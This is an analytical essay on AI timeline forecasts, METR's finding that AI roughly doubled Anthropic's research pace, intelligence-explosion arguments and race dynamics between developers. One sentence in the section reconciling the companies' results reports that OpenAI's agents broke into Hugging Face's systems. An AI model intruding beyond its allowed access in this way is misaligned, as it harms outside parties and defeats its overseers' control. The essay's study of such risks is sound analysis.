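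For a forecast, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. If horizons on real work are always three times shorter, AI needs 1.6 extra doublings, which take about six months at four months each. Even a constant thirtyfold gap adds only about 20 months. But if the gap keeps widening, horizons on real work are doubling more slowly than the benchmark suggests, and each remaining doubling adds to the delay. Redwood Research saw no sign that the gap on internal tasks was growing rapidly.

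### From a horizon to a date

Suppose that an Automated Coder needs a 50% horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, and that AI had a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026. The horizon then has to grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. If each doubling takes 207 days, close to the long-run average, the milestone arrives after about four years, in the spring of 2030. If each takes four months, it arrives after 2.3 years, in the late summer of 2028. If each takes METR's 89 days, it arrives after 1.7 years, around the start of 2028.

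The required horizon is as uncertain as the doubling time. The table gives the years needed from a starting point of 16 hours.

| Required 50% horizon | Doublings | At 207 days each | At 4 months each | At 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 1 work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 3.9 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 10 work-years | 10.3 | 5.8 years | 3.4 years | 2.5 years |
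| 100 work-years | 13.6 | 7.7 years | 4.5 years | 3.3 years |

These dates run from early 2027 to early 2034, although every cell uses the same starting measurement. The range of requirements is plausible, since in December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether one of 100 years would be needed. He was also thinking of the 80% horizon, which takes more doublings to reach a given length. Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, so it was 9.3 doublings away from a work-year, or about three years at four months per doubling.

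All of this assumes that each doubling takes as long as the one before. Many forecasters instead expect a "superexponential" trend, in which the doublings themselves get faster. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time (invented numbers again). AI then reaches the one-work-year horizon after 21 months instead of 28. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total, so the horizon would pass every finite length within that time. Raising the requirement from one work-year to a hundred would add about ten months, compared with more than two years on the steady trend. Someone who assumes this curve can therefore be quite vague about the required horizon and still get an early date.

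### The AI 2027 model and the dispute over its curve

The scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was based on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. The accompanying timelines model had two versions, the simpler of which extended the trend in METR's time horizons. The model's milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company with 30 copies of each of its coders, all as good as its best one and working 30 times faster. This milestone is somewhat more demanding than the later Automated Coder.

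With every setting at its median, the model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizon growth was superexponential, and 20 months later, in September 2028, if it was exponential. The choice of curve made a larger difference in the successor model of December 2025. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 with a superexponential trend, and the AI Futures Project reports that switching to an exponential trend moved it to 2034. An exponential trend with a four-month doubling time gave 2030.

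Critics of *AI 2027* soon questioned the shape of its trend curve. One reader asked why the team had drawn an upward-bending curve on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line already means exponential growth and would put the forecast dates years later. In a long critique of the timelines model, the pseudonymous blogger titotal found that its results were highly sensitive to the assumed curve.

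The team replied that it had three reasons to forecast faster progress than the straight line. The doubling time might already have shortened to about four months, as it seemed to in 2024 and 2025. The doublings might get easier at longer horizons. And AI could speed up its own development before it became superhuman at coding. The team also pointed out that it had nearly finished the scenario when METR published its trend, so its expectations did not come from the chart. Lifland disagreed with titotal about method but, by titotal's account, accepted some of the criticisms and promised several changes to the model's write-up.

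The best argument for a superexponential curve is that AI will one day outperform people at tasks of any length. Its horizon will then be infinite, and a steady exponential never reaches infinity. That is a good reason to expect the trend to become superexponential eventually, but a forecast for 2027 or 2030 depends on when the change starts. Kokotajlo himself doubted in December 2025 that it had started, because progress had also sped up since 2024 on other benchmarks, including ones that nobody expected to be superexponential. He thought it more likely that progress had sped up because companies had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They could not keep increasing it at that rate once it took up most of their training compute, so he thought it more likely than not that progress would slow within a year or two.

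### How the AI Futures model works

The group's successor model, the AI Futures Model, relates the time horizon to effective compute rather than to calendar time. A forecaster picks the horizon that an Automated Coder needs, extends the relationship to find the effective compute required, and then works out when the leading company will have that much. This extra step lets the forecast account for changes in the inputs to AI progress. If chip production or investment slows, effective compute grows more slowly and the forecast date moves later, even if the relationship between compute and time horizon stays the same.

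The calculation runs in a loop:

1. The forecaster projects the leading company's training compute, its computing power for experiments and its human workforce.
2. The company's coders and its AI agents together produce code, which lets researchers run experiments faster. Available computing power limits how many they can run.
3. Research taste, whether human or artificial, determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
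4. The resulting research makes the software more efficient, though each further gain takes more effort than the last.
5. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how good the next AI is at coding and research, and so feeds back into steps 2 and 3.

The group runs the model many times with different settings, some taken from data and others guessed, and calculates its probabilities from the results. Early in the loop, AI mostly helps by writing code. Once it does all the coding, more code helps little because the company lacks the computing power to run more experiments. From then on, progress depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste improves and how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

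With Lifland's median settings, this model gave a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the superexponential version of the old one. Hardly any of the difference came from new evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller speed-up from partly automated research. In the old model, doubling the pace of research wrongly doubled the growth of software efficiency forever, even as good ideas got harder to find. The old model also overestimated the benefit of partial automation. If full automation made research four times faster, the model would have put the speed-up at two times when AI was halfway there. A bug accounted for about half of the error in these intermediate values.

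Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about another year, treating experiment compute as a limit added one more, and other changed estimates accounted for the rest. So critics of the old model were right that it had serious faults. However, the largest correction concerned automation, and the new model's median settings kept the superexponential curve.

In August 2026 the group added two ways of setting the requirement that don't use time horizons. The one it trusts most is coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecaster tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes it doubles at a steady rate. The AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's median estimates as an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from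 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

The required level is clearer here than for horizons, but today's level is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. That figure came from a METR study that may have missed the developers who gain most from AI. Anthropic's staff had estimated an average of 4 in an April survey, but people may well exaggerate how much a tool helps them. The forecast is spring 2030 when starting from 1.04 and September 2027 when starting from 4.

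The other new method uses revenue. In December 2025 the group had tried the crudest version, which assumed that AI companies' revenue, then roughly $20 billion a year, would grow 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. In the August version, the group linked the leading developer's revenue to AI ability. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, but the group assumed slower growth from then on and guessed the revenue that would correspond to an Automated Coder.

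Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three methods share the rest of the model and the same few people chose the settings for each. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing, but concedes that it may have favoured settings that fit its existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of a simplified uplift model before he set his own figures.

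### How the dates have moved

In the 19 months after *AI 2027*, the group moved its forecasts later once and then earlier three times. The milestones in the table are not all the same, and the group gave its own final judgements as well as the models' outputs.

| Date | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | AGI: Kokotajlo's median 2028, Lifland's 2031; 2027 the most likely year | Starting point |
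| December 2025 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland mid-2032 | New model, with less speed-up from partly automated research |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier for the Automated Coder | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 | METR's report on Anthropic |

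In April 2026, the AI Futures Project gave Lifland's previous median as early 2032, a few months earlier than his December judgement of mid-2032. Most of the change in the forecasts that month came from measurements. METR had revised its method, and newly tested models had kept to the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The slowdown that Kokotajlo had thought likely hadn't begun. After seeing Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he required from three years to one, which removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

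In August 2026 the group made all its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. Until then it had not decided whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some of its forecasters had assumed that nobody would. If an earlier date included some allowance for delay, comparing it with an August or November date slightly exaggerates how much its forecasters changed their minds about the technology.

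Long before he had any of these models, Kokotajlo expected AGI soon. His median forecast was roughly 2070 in 2018, according to the AI Futures Project, and moved to 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by December 2022. His best-known early forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), relied almost entirely on intuition. Astral Codex Ten judges it remarkably accurate, although some events came years sooner than he had written. For example, AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. In December 2025 he moved his forecast later because of the model, even though his own sense was that coding would be automated within five years. This is some evidence against the suspicion that he builds models to justify what he already believes.

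The group also checks its scenario against events, which does not require choosing a required horizon. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August the estimate was 70–90%, depending on the measures included. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

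An average like this can hide a shortfall on the measure that matters most. A critic pointed out that, by the group's own estimate early in the year, AI was speeding up research by only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted, while benchmark scores and data centre construction pulled the average up. The group answered that AI companies' revenue, another sign of real usefulness, had since passed the scenario's prediction. It had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the scenario's starting point, so part of the shortfall was there from the start.

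Plain extrapolation erred in the opposite direction over the same period. In March 2025, Todd projected existing trends to the end of 2026, and by October 2026 he could see that his projections were too slow. Progress had been faster than those trends implied, but somewhat slower than in a scenario where AI accelerates its own development.

### The November 2026 forecast

On 10 November 2026, less than three months after their previous update, Lifland and colleagues published a forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected a SAR soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the report estimated that the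 company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. Progress was running at 1.9 times its historical rate, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so METR concluded that AI alone was raising the rate to 1.7 times. To compare this with *AI 2027*, it reproduced the scenario's broad course in its model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that the same speed-up appeared in the model only around April 2027, five months later than in reality. On this measure the scenario looked too slow, although it had looked too fast on most others.

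The group's own August model had not led it to expect this. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, it gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The authors therefore tried several methods:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
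| Extending how much each extra ECI point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

A simple model by Tom Davidson also gave superintelligence in about a year, assuming AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone. This would put a SAR in 2027 as well.

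The straight-line method is informative because it assumes no further acceleration. If AI keeps improving as fast as it has recently, the authors' median forecast for a SAR still falls in 2027. Automation would bring that date forward, and a return to the older, slower trend would push it back. The date also depends on how good AI's research taste is now, which is much harder to test than coding ability.

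The February 2027 date deserves less weight. It is based only on the few simulations that matched METR's estimate, which is reasonable if the model is sound and those simulations happen to have the right settings. But a match had less than a 4% chance under the model, so the model itself may be wrong, and then the matching simulations may be no better a guide than the rest. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution had then grown more slowly than in most of the simulations that matched the November figure alone.

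Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion. They had published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main result. Lifland habitually added time to his forecasts to allow for undiscovered mistakes. This helped with the first model, whose date for a superhuman coder he later thought too early, but it made his forecast worse in 2026, when the model had missed something that made progress faster.

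Most of the November methods rely on figures from one company, and the filtered model relies on METR's estimate of how much AI is helping there. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. If it were 1.3 times, and AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up would be only 1.24 times, and the filter would keep a very different set of simulations.

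## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

The forecasts of November 2026 depend on the claims that AI already makes one company's research much faster and that this effect will keep growing. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, although outsiders can check little of it. Supporting the second claim takes argument as well as measurements, because no company has yet handed its research over to AI entirely.

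### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The argument has four premises:

1. AI increases the amount of useful research that a company gets done.
2. More research makes AI more capable, so that it can do still more research.
3. Returns do not fall too fast. Each improvement takes more work to find than the last, but AI's capacity for work grows by more than enough to compensate.
4. Nothing else becomes the bottleneck. The main candidates are computing power, training data and judgement about which research to do.

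If all four hold, each round of improvement takes less time than the one before. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated research would compress many years of progress into months.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough for recursive self-improvement in the loose sense, but AI could double the pace of research without the pace rising any further. An intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising, which depends on premises 3 and 4.

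### The returns parameter

Premise 3 concerns how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. This number is usually written *r*. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a company gets out of the same chips. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, so a team of fixed size takes longer to double it each time.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research, the company's computing power stays fixed, and software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. By the definition of *r*, each doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the previous one, but twice as many researchers are doing it. Dividing the work by the workforce gives the time:

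time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones go as follows.

| *r* | Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | First three doublings, in months | Time to a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6 | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 12, 16, 22 | 9.9 years |

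Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1, even though in the second case AI still does all the work and keeps improving. The ratio in the formula plays the same role as *b* in the AI Futures Project's models. In this simple case, the *b* of 0.7 used for *AI 2027* corresponds to an *r* of about 2, and the later median *b* of 1.2 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8.

A bottleneck can stop the acceleration without any change in *r*. Suppose twice as many AI researchers get only 41% more research done, because they share the same chips for experiments. With *r* = 2, each doubling of efficiency also needs 41% more work than the last, so every doubling takes 12 months. Human labour can also be a bottleneck. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can never go more than ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest.

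Economists have started to model these effects together. "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" (Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, METR *Notes*, July 2026) discusses a new paper on whether the feedback from AI research could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. A measured speed-up does not settle this, because research can accelerate even if *r* is below 1 while AI is taking over more of the work. The slowdown would become visible only later, when AI had little human work left to take over. Growth in computing power would hide it even longer, because more chips produce progress whatever the value of *r*.

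### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. As Zvi recounts, they interviewed about 15 key employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

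The estimate that progress has become 1.9 times as fast comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, which covered only well-specified tasks, was that progress was "around twice" as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. METR considered a range of 1.3 to 3 plausible, which is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because it also allows for faults in the index.

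Anthropic had published lower estimates shortly before. In September it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model, and later at 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out, but nobody outside the company can test them.

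METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reposting of the report's opening, explains that they thought a clear speed-up would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on growing compute. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's software efficiency used to double each year, and that each doubling required doubling its cumulative research. Each year the company then had to do as much research as in its whole previous history. To make two years' progress in one, it would have to quadruple the total, which means doing three times as much research that year as in its whole previous history. Keeping up that pace would mean quadrupling the total again the next year, so annual research would have to quadruple each year instead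 of doubling.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. It can be consistent with METR's view of training compute, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments while its training runs keep growing at the same rate. But if those other inputs account for more of the speed-up than METR thinks, AI accounts for less than 80%.

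The comparison also depends on how fast Anthropic was improving before. METR warns that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Naam argues that much of the later acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Suppose its index rose 12 points a year in the earlier period, when 15 would have been normal for a leading company. At 1.9 times its old rate, it would now gain about 23 points a year, or 1.5 times the normal rate. With these invented figures, progress still accelerates, but 3 of the roughly 11 extra points a year only make up for the slow start.

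The index may also overstate progress because it measures tasks whose results are easy to check. In March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. An AI can therefore get better at passing tests faster than it becomes useful. But METR's estimate may be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

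The doubts about the baseline and the index make the size of the speed-up very uncertain, but they do not make it likely that AI contributes nothing. For that to be true, other inputs would have to explain nearly all of the increase, and the people with the best access to the data believe those inputs explain about a fifth of it.

### The redactions

METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and the public version relies largely on the benchmark index. METR could freely publish its general conclusions and say that Anthropic had made redactions and which findings depended on the redacted material.

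The missing evidence includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which is directly relevant to premise 4. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its staff had changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more detailed information, and they were not confident in their final view, which outsiders cannot check.

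Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other developers accelerate too, which would increase the risks that worry METR. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and says that OpenAI has published far more useful data. Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having despite them.

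McCandlish's reason is serious, but it does not apply equally to all the information. A technique that makes training more efficient would help a competitor, but it is harder to see how a competitor could use METR's bare estimate of how long a given bottleneck will take to matter. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal for questions this important, and adds that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine the evidence. Publishing all the evidence might therefore not settle the matter, although other experts could at least interpret it themselves.

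Anthropic's earlier public statements had been more cautious. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, which also read a private version of the report, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

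METR's and Anthropic's assessments are closer than they look, because they describe different quantities. METR's figure of 1.9 is the ratio of Anthropic's present pace of progress to its past pace, whatever the cause. Anthropic compared research with AI to research without it, and METR's central estimate for that is about 1.7, also below 2. The distinction matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to what its models can do and includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, thinks Anthropic seems to have crossed that threshold already. If the threshold requires AI alone to double the pace, METR's central estimate is slightly too low, but the gap is much smaller than the estimate's margin of error.

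McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. On 5 November he promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing and where it stands against the policy.

### Why METR gives little weight to the twelvefold figure

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5, they had estimated about half that. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company.

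Even experienced people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them, and can believe it speeds them up when it slows them down. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. The tools of 2026 are far better, so the trial does not show that AI slows Anthropic's staff down.

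METR had criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys before. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the number of respondents, the survey's framing and its coarse questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR has surveyed 349 technical workers itself. According to METR's *Featured Research*, they put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, and METR suspects that even this is too high.

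The twelvefold figure could be accurate and still be consistent with METR's estimate for the company. A twelvefold gain is about 3.6 doublings, so if AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, each doubling of staff productivity raises the company's pace by only about 16%. This would make sense if staff mostly wait for experiments to finish, or if they use the extra capacity for work that was not worth doing before. Respondents may instead have had in mind only the tasks where AI helps most. If AI does 60% of someone's work 12 times faster and leaves the other 40% unchanged, that person is 2.2 times as productive overall.

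Records of finished work do not rely on people's memory, but they are also hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies each researcher's total output more than doubled, though others at METR disagree. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be and that AI does not use more lines for the same job. If AI used twice as many, the eightfold increase in code would represent a fourfold increase in work done.

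The code may not be as good as before. *My picture of the present in AI* describes AI-written code that nobody fully understands, including the AI, and that fails more often as a result. The essay adds that this is not a disaster for much AI research, because researchers usually work on fairly small, self-contained projects.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000. AI agents ran for a total of 3.1 hours for every hour people worked. Before June, they had run for less than one.

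These figures measure how much AI is used, so an agent that runs all night on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that finds a better training method. The number of experiments per researcher is a more direct measure of research, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company had also acquired much more computing power since then, and it does not say how much of the increase is due to AI.

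The September report also found that high-level planning made up only a very small part of what the agents produced, and that people still decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and to limit progress later. It expects computing power to limit progress too, and events in August suggest that computing power is already scarce. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the number of chips assigned to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips ready, as they would if they had more ideas than they could test.

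OpenAI's second report, of 18 November 2026, covered a longer period and used revised methods. Agents' unaided success rate had risen from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Yet OpenAI's models had improved only slightly faster than their earlier trend, as measured by a general capability index.

Both results can be true, because finishing a task is only one of many steps toward a better model. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers have to design improvements, write tests, build infrastructure, catch bugs and fit the successful ideas into a main training run, and a failure at "any part of the research process can constrain the entire loop". There is probably also a delay before better agents lead to better models. An agent that became good at four-hour tasks in the autumn can have contributed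 little to a model that finished training in the summer.

### Naam's objection

Naam thinks that benchmarks exaggerate AI's ability in real research partly because they need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and such tasks are tidier than ordinary work. He estimates 80% horizons of 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, while benchmark scores imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for researchers who give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks. As evidence that the gap is widening, he cites OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

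This fits the large gains in OpenAI's November report better than it first appears to. METR's S-shaped curve converts success rates into time horizons. If three and six hours are taken as the task lengths for the two groups, the earlier success rates give a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The later rates give about 2 hours 20 minutes and 17 minutes. The 50% horizon has grown 2.6-fold, while the 80% horizon has barely changed. A curve through two points is a crude estimate, especially for tasks much shorter than those in either group, though 17 minutes is close to what Naam found by his own method. These estimates suggest that agents have become much more likely to complete a long task but still fail at too many short ones to raise the 80% horizon much.

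Which horizon matters depends on how people use AI. An unsupervised agent has to be reliable because its mistakes accumulate, so Naam's figures are good evidence that AI cannot yet run research alone. They are weaker evidence against the speed-up that METR reported, because METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, who can discard a failed attempt or correct it halfway. At OpenAI, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, but those researchers may still have saved most of a day.

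Part of the gap also comes from different ways of measuring task length. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would reduce his 33-fold and 41-fold gaps to about threefold and fourfold. The slow growth he reports is harder to explain this way, since a constant difference in measurement would not widen the gap. However, OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents harder and more open-ended work as they improve. If the tasks within each length group are getting harder, the success rates understate the improvement. OpenAI could check this by giving its newest agents the tasks it gave the old ones in January.

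Naam's objection weakens forecasts more than it weakens METR's finding. Anyone who predicts full automation by extending a benchmark trend has to explain why reliability in real work will follow that trend. Kwa, for example, thinks AI already provides a large gain, but in February 2026 he used a simple model to estimate that AI research would be 99% automated around 2032.

### How both companies' results could be right

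METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, while OpenAI reported growth only slightly above trend. Neither has to be mistaken.

One explanation is that Anthropic gets more help from its AI. *My picture of the present in AI* says engineering has probably sped up more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind, partly because Anthropic's best internal models are better for this work. But engineering is only one part of research. OpenAI's agents have also clearly become much more useful, so better models at Anthropic could explain some of the difference but probably not all of it.

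The companies also started from different positions. If Anthropic was behind and improving slowly before October 2025, part of its acceleration was a return to the normal pace of a leading company. OpenAI would show no such effect if it had been near the front throughout. Both could then be gaining a similar number of points a year now, even though Anthropic's pace had increased by a much larger factor.

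After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure and restored it with tight restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. AI may have been speeding up OpenAI's research while the restrictions slowed it, leaving total growth close to trend. But the interruption lasted weeks, so it can explain only a small part of a difference measured over a year.

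The choice of models may also matter. METR's estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it includes Anthropic's newest internal models. If OpenAI's index leaves out comparable models, it will show an acceleration later.

OpenAI and Anthropic could let others test much of this without revealing how they train their models. Each could publish the score of every model, released or not, on the same index, along with the date its training finished. If the two companies' scores are now rising at a similar rate, Anthropic's slow start explains most of the difference. If Anthropic's are rising much faster, its AI is probably helping it more. The dates would also show whether growth in OpenAI's scores slowed after July and then recovered.

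## The argument that competition makes developers less careful

A company that expects AI to speed up its own development has a reason to hurry, because a small lead now could become a large one later. The argument that this hurry is dangerous, even if every developer would prefer to be careful, has four premises:

1. Being first is worth much more than being second.
2. Safety work costs time, so a careful developer is more likely to lose.
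3. A serious accident would harm everyone, whoever caused it.
4. Developers cannot verify that a rival is holding back, or enforce an agreement to do so.

If these assumptions hold, a developer that stops to test its AI lowers its chance of winning and gains little safety, because a less careful rival may win and cause the accident anyway. Every developer can reason this way, so they all test less and run a larger risk than they would have chosen together.

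Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out much of this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three worked at OpenAI. They treated companies as pure profit-seekers only to examine a worst case, and thought that other motives mostly favour care. Even well-meaning developers still face competitive pressure, though, and one that believes its rivals would handle powerful AI badly has an extra reason to build it first.

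### A two-developer example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two developers are racing to build a powerful AI. Each either tests its AI thoroughly or skips the tests. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips the tests, that developer wins 80% of the time. A tested AI causes a catastrophe 5% of the time and an untested one 20% of the time.

A developer values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at *b*, and a catastrophe at 0. If *b* is 1, it doesn't care who wins, and if *b* is 0, it thinks losing is as bad as a catastrophe. If a developer skips testing and its rival doesn't, the developer wins safely 64% of the time (80% of 80%) and the rival 19% of the time (95% of 20%), so the developer's expected payoff is 0.64 + 0.19*b*. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

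| The developer's choice | If the rival tests | If the rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.475 + 0.475*b* | 0.19 + 0.64*b* |
| Skip | 0.64 + 0.19*b* | 0.4 + 0.4*b* |

Testing is better for a developer when *b* is above about 0.58 if its rival tests, but *b* must be above 0.875 if the rival skips testing. These thresholds divide the values of *b* into three ranges, and the next table gives one case from each.

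| *b* | Both test | Skips alone | Tests alone | Both skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

When *b* is 0.3, the developers face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by skipping testing, whatever the other does, so both skip it and get 0.52, although each would have got 0.62 if both had tested. Each still wins half the time, but the chance of a catastrophe rises from 5% to 20%.

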